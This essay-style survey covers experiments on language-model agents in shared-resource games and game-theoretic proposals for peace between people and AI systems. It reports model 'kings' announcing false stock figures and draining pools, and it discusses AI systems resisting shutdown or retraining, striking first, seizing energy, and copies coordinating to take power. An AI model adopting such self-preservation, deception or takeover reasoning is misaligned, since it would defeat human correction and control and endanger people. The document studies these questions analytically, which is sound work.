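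Small changes in wording had even larger effects. Rehm asked agents to vote on another law that would expel one named member, and sometimes added a short note to the ballot. With no note, agents in the severe shortage accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and an instruction to act in their own interest lowered it to 2.5%. Approval for expelling a peer fell by 28 points after a note that removal required a proven violation and a prior warning, but by only 10 after a note that the peer would not survive. These effects, like those of the layout changes that Ye and colleagues tested, make it hard to conclude that the models have any fixed willingness to sacrifice.

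### Draining a reserve that could have lasted

Rehm's agents could write laws and discuss them. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) removed both abilities and tested how severe a shortage must be to cause overuse. Four copies of one model acted as small electricity producers with a surplus by day and a shortage at night. They could store energy privately, give some to a shared reserve, cut their own use, or draw on the reserve. The researchers instructed each agent to keep its own supply going and warned that heavy use could reduce future capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agents to cooperate.

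The reserve regrew fastest when it was half full. The four producers needed 11 kilowatt-hours from it each round, and the researchers varied only how much it could regrow. The table shows the average percentage by which the reserve fell below the half-full level over 24 rounds and ten runs.

| Most the reserve could regrow in a round | 13.75 | 11.00 | 10.00 | 9.17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 13 | 39 |
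| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.5 | 24 | 46 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 36 | 58 |

All three models conserved the reserve as long as it could replace what they needed, and overused it as soon as it couldn't. In the last column, they nearly emptied it in 29 of the 30 runs. They could have closed the gap if each producer had given up only about half a kilowatt-hour of the 10 it used each night.

Selfishness alone doesn't explain this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what purely self-interested users would do under the same rules. If such users gave each round 95% of the weight of the one before, they would keep the reserve going even in the harshest condition. At 90%, they would drain it about as badly as the models did. This weight works like the chance *p* of another round in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models therefore behaved as if they gave too little weight to their own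 future supply, but they may instead have planned badly or misunderstood how the reserve regrew, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

More reasoning did not reliably help. In the harshest condition, it reduced Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10% but made no clear difference to the other two models. The agents had no way to bind one another, so even an agent that worked out what the group should do could not make it happen alone.

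### What people did with a king's power

So far, the agents had equal rights to the stock. In 2011, James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker published an experiment in which one person could take more than the others. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) describes that experiment and adapts it for language models.

Cox, Ostrom and Walker recruited 280 people at two American universities and put them in 70 groups of four, each of which played once. In the version relevant here, each group shared a pool of $120, and each person could take up to $30 in steps of $3. Every $3 taken earned the taker $1, and every $3 left in the pool earned all four people 75 cents each. Taking $3 therefore always left the taker 25 cents better off but cost the group $2. If everyone took nothing, each earned $30, and if everyone took the limit, each earned $10.

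In some groups, everyone chose at the same time. In others, three "workers" chose first, and a "boss" saw their choices before taking up to $30. In a third kind, three "peasants" chose first, and a "king" could then take any amount of what was left.

The 19 kings took $18.16 on average. By the payoff rule, that earned the average king about $1.50 more than taking nothing, and cost each peasant about $4.50. It was still far from the most he could take. The peasants' limits meant that at least $30 always remained, and a king who cared only about money would have taken all of it, because the game had no later rounds. (Borah reports that the peasants left $13.41, which cannot be the total. If it is the average that each of them left out of a possible $30, a typical king could have taken about $70.)

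Kings took much less when the money had started out as private property. In a second version with equivalent payoffs, each person began with $30 and chose how much to put into a common fund, and kings took only 63 cents on average. People may feel freer to take from a pool that belongs to everyone than from one that others have filled with their own money.

### Models as bosses and kings

Borah turned the experiment into a game of twelve rounds. The money left in the pool doubles after each round, up to $120, and the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. Four copies of one model play as equals, with one as boss, or with one as king. In a fourth version, only the king sees the true size of the pool, and announces a figure to the peasants before they choose. The table shows the percentage of five runs in which the pool lasted all twelve rounds.

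| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces the stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | 90 | 47 | 23 | 13 |

Borah tested five more models and found the same order overall. Across all eleven models, the average survival rate was about a third lower with a boss than among equals, and 73% lower with a king. Gemini-3.1-Flash was an exception, since its pool survived every run with an ordinary king.

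Most kings ruined themselves as well as the peasants. Suppose the peasants take $12 each and leave $84. A king who takes it all earns $28, and the game ends. If he takes $24, the remaining $60 grows back to $120, and he earns $8 for what he took plus $15 from the pool. Repeated for twelve rounds, that comes to $276. GPT-4o-mini's kings took $72.60 on average in the first round. The four members of their groups together earned about $42 in the whole game, while each member of a group of equals earned about $258.

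Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain this either. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount on all 50 questions about how much to take. Borah also replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two of the models. Their behaviour hardly changed, so they were probably not just imitating tyrants from stories.

Limiting the strongest agent's power worked better than relying on its restraint. The boss and the king both move last and see what the others took. The only difference is that the boss can take at most $30. The six models' pools lasted 8.2 rounds on average with the limit and 4.5 without it. Borah likens the limit to the graduated penalties that Ostrom found in lasting commons. The comparison is loose, because people can still break a rule that carries a penalty, whereas the boss cannot exceed the limit.

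GPT-4o's kings held back as long as it benefited them, taking about $15 a round through round eleven and about $75 in the last. In their written reasoning, they justified the increase by saying that no rounds remained. The peasants reasoned the same way. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last round removes the reason to cooperate in earlier rounds too. Here, a powerful king still has a reason to leave enough in round eleven, because the pool regrows whether or not anyone rewards his restraint.

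Kings who could announce the size of the pool gave a false figure, usually too low, in 108 of 115 rounds. The false figures did not make the pool collapse significantly sooner than it did under an ordinary king, but they made the division of the money less equal.

Borah compares the amounts that human and model kings took in the first round:

| King | Average taken |
|---|---|
| o3 | $12.60 |
| GPT-4o | $17.40 |
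| **People** | $18.16 |
| GPT-5 | $25.80 |
| o4-mini | $28.80 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $60.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $72.60 |

GPT-4o's figure is close to the people's, but the people knew they would play only once, so restraint cost them money. The models knew that eleven more rounds would follow, which gave them a selfish reason to hold back. GPT-4o's figure is therefore weak evidence that it shared whatever scruples the people had, and the greediest models did worse than the table suggests.

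Five runs are also very few. If a model's pool survived 40% of the time in the long run, it would still fail in all five runs about one time in thirteen, so a zero in the survival table doesn't mean that survival is impossible. The overall decline is much better supported because it appears across many models. But the six models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

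### Paying a fair share whatever the risk

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They chose models that a company might run in large numbers, so their results do not cover the most capable systems of late 2026. The results of Rehm and Borah do not cover those systems either.

In their game, six players try to prevent a disaster. Each starts with 40 units of money and can pay 0, 2 or 4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reaches 120, everyone keeps the money they have left. If it falls short, they all lose that money with a known probability. A player who pays an equal share of the 120 pays 20 and keeps 20. If nobody pays, each player has a chance of keeping all 40, which is worth 36 on average when the risk of disaster is 10%. Paying is better for the group only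 if the risk is above 50%.

In an earlier experiment with the same rules, people reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every risk level above zero. Four also paid at zero risk, when the money protected nothing. The table shows what an average player paid when six copies of a model played together. In the last three columns, the prompt used neutral wording and told each player that only its own final payoff mattered.

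| Model | No risk, ordinary prompt | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| *Best for the group* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

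Only GPT-5.6 Luna paid little when the risk was low and its share when the risk was high, and it did so only after the prompt gave it a selfish goal. Strong dislike of risk could explain why a player pays 20 units to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but not why a player pays when there is no risk. Several models correctly identified the more profitable choice when asked about it separately, but kept paying as before.

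Although these models' contributions look like restraint, they seem to come more from a habit of equal sharing than from the game's incentives. The habit is useful when the danger is real and everyone shares it. But with partners who never contributed, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each wasted more than 11 units per game after the target was out of reach.

When every player pays exactly an equal share, a single missed payment of 2 units could also make the other 118 useless. Qwen3-235B tended to pay 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite players always reached the target, but when Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Groups that habitually paid too much could absorb a missed payment.

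### When users copy whoever earns more

People who use AI assistants may switch to whichever kind seems to do best for its owner. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 512 users. Each chose a model and told it to write a strategy that was either selfish or good for the group, and users tended to copy others who earned more. They played three games, including one with a shared resource like the fishery, in groups of 4 and of 64. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and the users ended up badly off.

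The rules of the resource game may explain why group size matters. A greedy user takes twice as much as a restrained one, whatever the size of the group. If everyone is restrained, the stock grows back completely. With one greedy user in a group of 4, it grows back to 84% of its full size, so that user soon notices the loss. In a group of 64, it grows back to 99%, and the greedy user bears hardly any of the loss.

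Willis and colleagues deliberately made the users' assistants anonymous. Each could see how many others had held back in the last round, but not which ones, and they could not communicate. This setup may be realistic for thousands of programs drawing on one online service, but it also rules out the monitoring and penalties that Ostrom's communities relied on. We therefore cannot tell from the simulation whether large groups of assistants would fail if they could identify and punish the greedy ones.

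## Proposals for mutual restraint between humans and AI systems

The language models in the shared fisheries could harm only one another. A more capable AI system might have goals that conflict with people's goals, and enough power to fight for its own. Several writers have asked whether people and such systems could still have good reasons to leave each other alone.

### Why each side might strike first

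The most detailed proposal is *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), which considers AI systems that have goals at least partly different from people's, can predict how people will react, and are moderately powerful. People can't reliably control such a system, but it can't be sure of defeating them either.

Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals overlap with the owner's by only 40%, the owner gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The system can't pursue its other goals in its spare time, because all its time and earnings belong to the owner. It will not achieve those goals if the owner switches it off or retrains it, so it has reason to resist. The police and the courts would back the owner, so the system has reason to disable them too. The owner gets the benefit of switching the system off, but everyone shares the risk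 that it will fight back.

Each side can attack or ignore the other. For people, attacking means switching the system off, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI system, it means anything that stops people from pursuing their own goals. Both have reason to make an attack final, since an opponent who survives may strike back. Salib and Goldstein give these payoffs, with the AI system's first:

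| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These are the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs multiplied by a thousand. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. They also can't rely on later punishment to keep the peace, because a successful attack ends the game.

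Threatening the AI system with penalties would not help. It already expects people to switch it off if they can, so it has nothing more to lose.

Only the order of the payoffs matters, and it depends on the assumptions that an attacker can seize valuable resources, that striking first is better than having to defend, and that war between two prepared sides destroys the most. Salib and Goldstein accept that the situation might instead be a stag hunt, and they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case. An AI system that needed few resources might well be in a stag hunt, because it would gain little by seizing everyone else's and might prefer peace as long as people left it alone.

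### Why protection alone may not be enough

An obvious remedy is to give AI systems a right not to be deleted or have their goals changed. Owners could still make them work almost entirely for human ends. Salib and Goldstein model this by replacing the human attack with exploitation:

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

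The equilibrium is now for people to exploit the AI system and for the system to obey. If people exploit it, the system gets 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by rebelling. If it obeys, people get 3,500 by exploiting it and 3,000 by leaving it alone. Both sides do better than they would in a war, but the peace depends on people continuing to exploit the system. If they stopped, it could raise its payoff from 3,000 to 5,000 by attacking them.

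The equilibrium is also fragile. The AI system needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience, and people need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, so the total to be divided must exceed 4,000. It is 5,000 in the table. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no amount of protection could produce this equilibrium.

Salib and Goldstein also doubt that people could make such a promise believable. Everything the AI system gains from protection is a loss to its owner, who would therefore benefit from withdrawing the protection later. And if people expect the system to grow stronger, they have reason to attack it while they still can. Political scientists call this a Thucydides Trap, after the ancient historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens.

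### How trade could make peace pay

A contract in which humans and AI systems promised not to attack each other would be worthless, because the winner of a war would leave no court in which to sue. But courts can enforce small contracts. For example, an AI system might agree to design a vaccine in return for some computing time to use as it liked.

Without a court, a single exchange of this kind is a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, because each side would like to receive the goods without paying for them. A court can make a side that cheats pay compensation. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side then gets 2 points if one breaks the contract and 3 if both keep it, so both keep it.

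They would therefore give AI systems the right to make contracts, along with two other rights that make contracts worth having. Without a right to property, an owner or a government could confiscate whatever the system earned, and without a right to sue for deliberate harm, people could threaten the system instead of making it offers. Portuguese inquisitors, for example, targeted rich merchants because they could extort the merchants' wealth. The law already gives all three rights to companies, which are also not human.

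Three points from a trade look trivial beside 5,000 from an attack, but trade can continue and an attack happens only once. After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 points. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the game becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

This conclusion requires continued trade to be much more certain than the number of rounds suggests. If *p* is the chance of another round, trade is worth 3/(1 − *p*) points on average, which exceeds 5,000 only if *p* is above 0.9994. Salib and Goldstein say that allowing for discounting would generally just require more rounds, but if *p* is below that level, no number of rounds is enough. If *p* is 0.9, each round of trade would have to be worth more than 500 points.

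They also assume that an attacker finishes with 5,000 points in total, however much it earned beforehand, so an attacker gives up everything it earned from years of trade. A real war might destroy some of those earnings, but not all. In one of their examples, an AI system wants only to discover prime numbers, and a war would not undo the discoveries it had already made. If attackers keep their past earnings, only the prospect of future trade restrains them.

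The difference is large in the three-round example in their appendix, where each round of trade adds 4 points and a one-sided attack brings 10. Trading in all three rounds earns 12. A player who trades twice and then attacks would get 18 if she kept her earnings from trade, so she would attack in the last round. Her partner could foresee this, and trade would break down from the start, as it does in other games with a known end.

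### When both sides would rather trade

If peace is worth more than an attack, the game is a stag hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Each side wants to trade if the other will, but not if the other is about to attack.

Let *V* be the value of lasting trade and *q* the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is worth *qV*. Attacking is worth 5,000 if the other side trades and 1,000 if it attacks, or 1,000 + 4,000*q* on average. A player should therefore trade only if

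$$q > \frac{1000}{V-4000}$$

| Value of lasting trade | Trade only if the chance that the other side will is above |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |
| 50,000 | 2% |

Salib and Goldstein think that trade is also the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the other will do. With their payoffs, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to trade or attack should trade only if lasting trade is worth more than 6,000. If it is worth barely more than 5,000, a very small doubt about the other player justifies an attack.

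This gives people a reason to make their intentions clear early. Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights before AI systems are strong enough to be dangerous. People could still take everything a system produces then, so offering to share it would mean giving something up, which is more convincing than a mere statement. But people might find the rights hard to withdraw if the plan went badly. Salib and Goldstein think people would quickly unite to withdraw them after a frightening attack. That is probably true, but it also makes the original promise less reassuring.

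They cite some evidence that trade leads to peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as linking it with conflict. These findings make the general idea more plausible, but the trading partners were all human, and none could copy themselves or become many times more capable within a few years.

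### An illustration of when an attack pays

The main objection is that trade may not restrain an AI system that becomes likely to win. The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose peace brings an AI system 3 points a round and has a 0.9 chance of continuing after each round. It is then worth 3/0.1, or 30 points. An attack wins 100 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If *s* is the chance of success, the attack pays when

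$$100s > 30, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s > 0.3$$

An AI system might therefore attack even if it expected to lose two times out of three. The table shows how the threshold changes.

| | Value of peace | Prize | Attack pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 30 | 100 | 30% |
| Chance of continuing rises to 0.95 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Trade brings only 1 point a round | 10 | 100 | 10% |
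| War destroys half the prize | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| War destroys three quarters of it | 30 | 25 | Never |

People could keep the peace by making trade more valuable or more secure, or by making victory less rewarding. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if people were losing a war. An AI system might need those chips badly, while people could get by with ordinary computers. An off switch that only sometimes worked would also help by making an AI system's attack less likely to succeed.

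Peace can fail early if people expect it to end soon. Suppose people face the same payoffs and think that after ten more rounds the AI system will be strong enough to destroy them. Peace is then worth about 19.5 points to them instead of 30, so they have reason to attack if their chance of success is above 19.5%. If the AI system can work this out, it has reason to strike first. The truce in France collapsed in a similar way, after the Huguenots came to fear an attack.

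Peace may also become less fair as power shifts. In another example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Fighting is worth 40% to each side, so each prefers any peaceful division that gives it more. If the AI system's chance of winning rose to 80%, fighting would be worth 64% to it and 16% to people. Both could still gain from peace, but people might have to accept as little as 17% of the resources.

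### Copies, and systems that no longer need people

A human conspirator needs allies, who will want a share of the gains and may betray him. In the illustration, an AI system that had to promise its allies three quarters of the 100 points would keep only 25, less than it gets from peace. It would not have to promise any points to copies of itself that shared its goal. Copying therefore weakens one of the main obstacles to seizing power.

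*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a game in which humanity and AI are each a single player with two choices is a simplification. Real dealings would involve many people, and perhaps many AI systems. Salib and Goldstein think the first AI system of this kind may be a single player, because copies with identical goals could act as one.

Having more AI systems could make peace more or less secure. Independent systems might join one another in an attack. But those that own property would depend on the courts that protect it, and they might fear that a system willing to rob people would rob them next. Copies of the same system may not stay united if they develop different goals or compete for the same chips.

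The value of trade also depends on people having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, which gave Hanna a reason to buy candles from the slower Josef. Hanna was short of time, but an AI system that can copy itself is more likely to run short of chips or energy. If chips are scarce, it may prefer to hire people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for its own goals. It could pay them in energy or vaccine formulas, which it could spare more easily than chips.

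If an AI system is short of energy, people are its competitors, because they need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that the system would then have reason to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They add that a more powerful system might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors. They also argue that greater ability can make human help more valuable, because it raises the value of the system's own computing time.

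But comparative advantage gave Hanna no reason to trade fairly with Josef if she could exploit him instead, and the same holds for an AI system. Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore also requires that an AI system would lose a lot by going to war with people, but a system far stronger than people might win with few losses.

### What law could add

Giving AI systems property also gives them something to lose, so courts could fine them or ban them from certain kinds of business. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to slow the growth of AI power. The law could forbid a system from improving its own abilities without human oversight, or from buying weapons or political influence, and could require it to report how it uses computing power. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, to improve themselves or to keep their affairs private. Because an offence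 might do no immediate harm, the penalty would have to reflect how much it helped the system escape control.

Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems these rights is much more likely to reduce danger than to increase it. They argue that people can control a weak system whether or not it has rights, and that nothing would restrain an overwhelmingly strong one. A moderately powerful system would attack if it had no rights, so at worst the rights delay the war. They admit that the delay could let the system grow strong enough to make the war hopeless for people.

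This argument depends heavily on the claim that war is otherwise almost certain. If the original game is a stag hunt, people and AI systems might have kept the peace without the rights, and the extra wealth could make a system more dangerous. Legal limits on its growth would then be especially important. They would have to work before the system could defeat the police, because after that it could ignore fines.

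### Respect for boundaries

Restraint might also come from a norm that very different agents would all have reason to adopt. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has proposed respect for boundaries as such a norm. A boundary separates an agent from its surroundings, as skin does for an animal or a wall does for a house. *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, a post by another writer, explains Critch's distinction between infiltration, in which outside influences get past the boundary, and exfiltration, in which what is inside gets out.

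For example, someone selling a used computer hopes for $500 to $800, and the buyer might normally pay $550. If the buyer can tell from her face that she is pleased with his offer, he may push the price lower. She then does worse because he saw a reaction she would rather have hidden.

The post argues that groups that respect boundaries will do better than groups that don't. For example, a poker player may pretend to match a bet without putting in all the money, to see how the others react. If they let him get away with it, honest players can leave for a table where they can trust one another. Cheats then end up with worse partners, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

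This works only if honest parties can recognise a cheat and leave to deal with someone else. People who share a planet with a much stronger AI system cannot leave, and the system may have no need to deal with them.

Critch's later idea, presented in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), relies on what different agents would agree about. It borrows from the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people can coordinate without communicating. For instance, two friends who lose each other in a strange town may both go to the railway station because each expects the other to go there. Critch imagines a very diverse population of intelligent beings who all try to give the same answer to a moral question. They know the question and something about the pressures that shape successful civilisations. An action has "Schelling goodness" if they would converge on the answer "good".

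If they were asked about stealing, they might reason that a civilisation whose members constantly rob one another must spend a lot on guards and locks and will struggle to grow. Each would expect the others to notice this, so "bad" is a natural answer.

A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* objected that the result depends on how one asks the question. A civilisation that robs outsiders might ask separately about stealing from one's own group and stealing from others, and expect everyone to agree that the first is bad and the second is good. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes Schelling goodness will protect people from AI systems, because people may be the outsiders.

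Even a clear answer would not give every agent a reason to act on it. The players succeed if their answers match, however they behave afterwards. Hume's sensible knave could answer "bad" like everyone else and still steal when it was safe.

### Decency that does not depend on advantage

People may also have reason to treat AI systems well when they gain nothing by it. Carlsmith's *Being nicer than Clippy* defends this kind of restraint. Clippy is an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips, and it would kill everyone for their atoms.

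Carlsmith thinks that better aims would not be enough to make someone nicer than Clippy. A utilitarian who cared only about maximizing pleasure might also want to replace human bodies with something that produced it more efficiently. A nice agent gives some weight to what others want, simply because they want it. Carlsmith cites an interview in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer run by very slow aliens. In this scenario, Fridman dislikes how the aliens run their society and could escape by killing them all. Yudkowsky accepts that Fridman wouldn't kill them, because he is nice.

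Carlsmith recommends not killing or enslaving agents with other values, treating them with respect, and helping them on their own terms when that requires little sacrifice. This does not mean giving them whatever they want. He rejects the view that morality consists only of satisfying preferences, partly because some people's preferences are sadistic.

He tests the idea on a community of people who love paperclips. They are kind and obey the law, but they spend nearly all their spare money on paperclips, which fill their garages and living rooms. Most liberals would leave them alone, as they would a stamp collector or a fan of noise music. Someone who thinks the hobby is a terrible waste and could get it banned is being tolerant if she leaves it alone.

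Carlsmith uses the case to separate two fears about AI. One is that AI systems will kill people, steal from them or overthrow their governments. Doing so would violate boundaries that almost every society protects, and people could use force to defend themselves. The other is that AI systems will gain so much power that their values, rather than human ones, shape the future. If they did this peacefully and lawfully, ordinary liberal principles would give people much less reason to stop them. He stresses that he is not predicting that AI systems with conflicting goals will behave like these harmless collectors.

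The comparison becomes harder when the collectors are rich. Suppose they own 1% of all wealth, and their share grows in value by 10% a year while everyone else's grows by 2%. After 61 years they would own more than half of all wealth, without stealing anything. Carlsmith asks whether a society could tax rich paperclip-lovers to help poor people who prefer staples, and says he has no settled answer to such questions. The right to do as one likes at home also has limits. Parents may not torture their children there, and he thinks people who create digital minds that can suffer should likewise not be allowed to torture them.

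Carlsmith's argument gives people who accept it a reason to spare an AI system that is too weak to resist and has nothing to trade, like the creatures of inferior strength that Hume left to human kindness. It does less to protect people from a strong AI system, because a system that gives no weight to what people want has no such reason to spare them. Yudkowsky thinks that niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and that AI systems will not have it by default. Carlsmith allows that Yudkowsky may be right, and unlike Critch, he does not claim that many kinds of agents would converge on the ethic he recommends.
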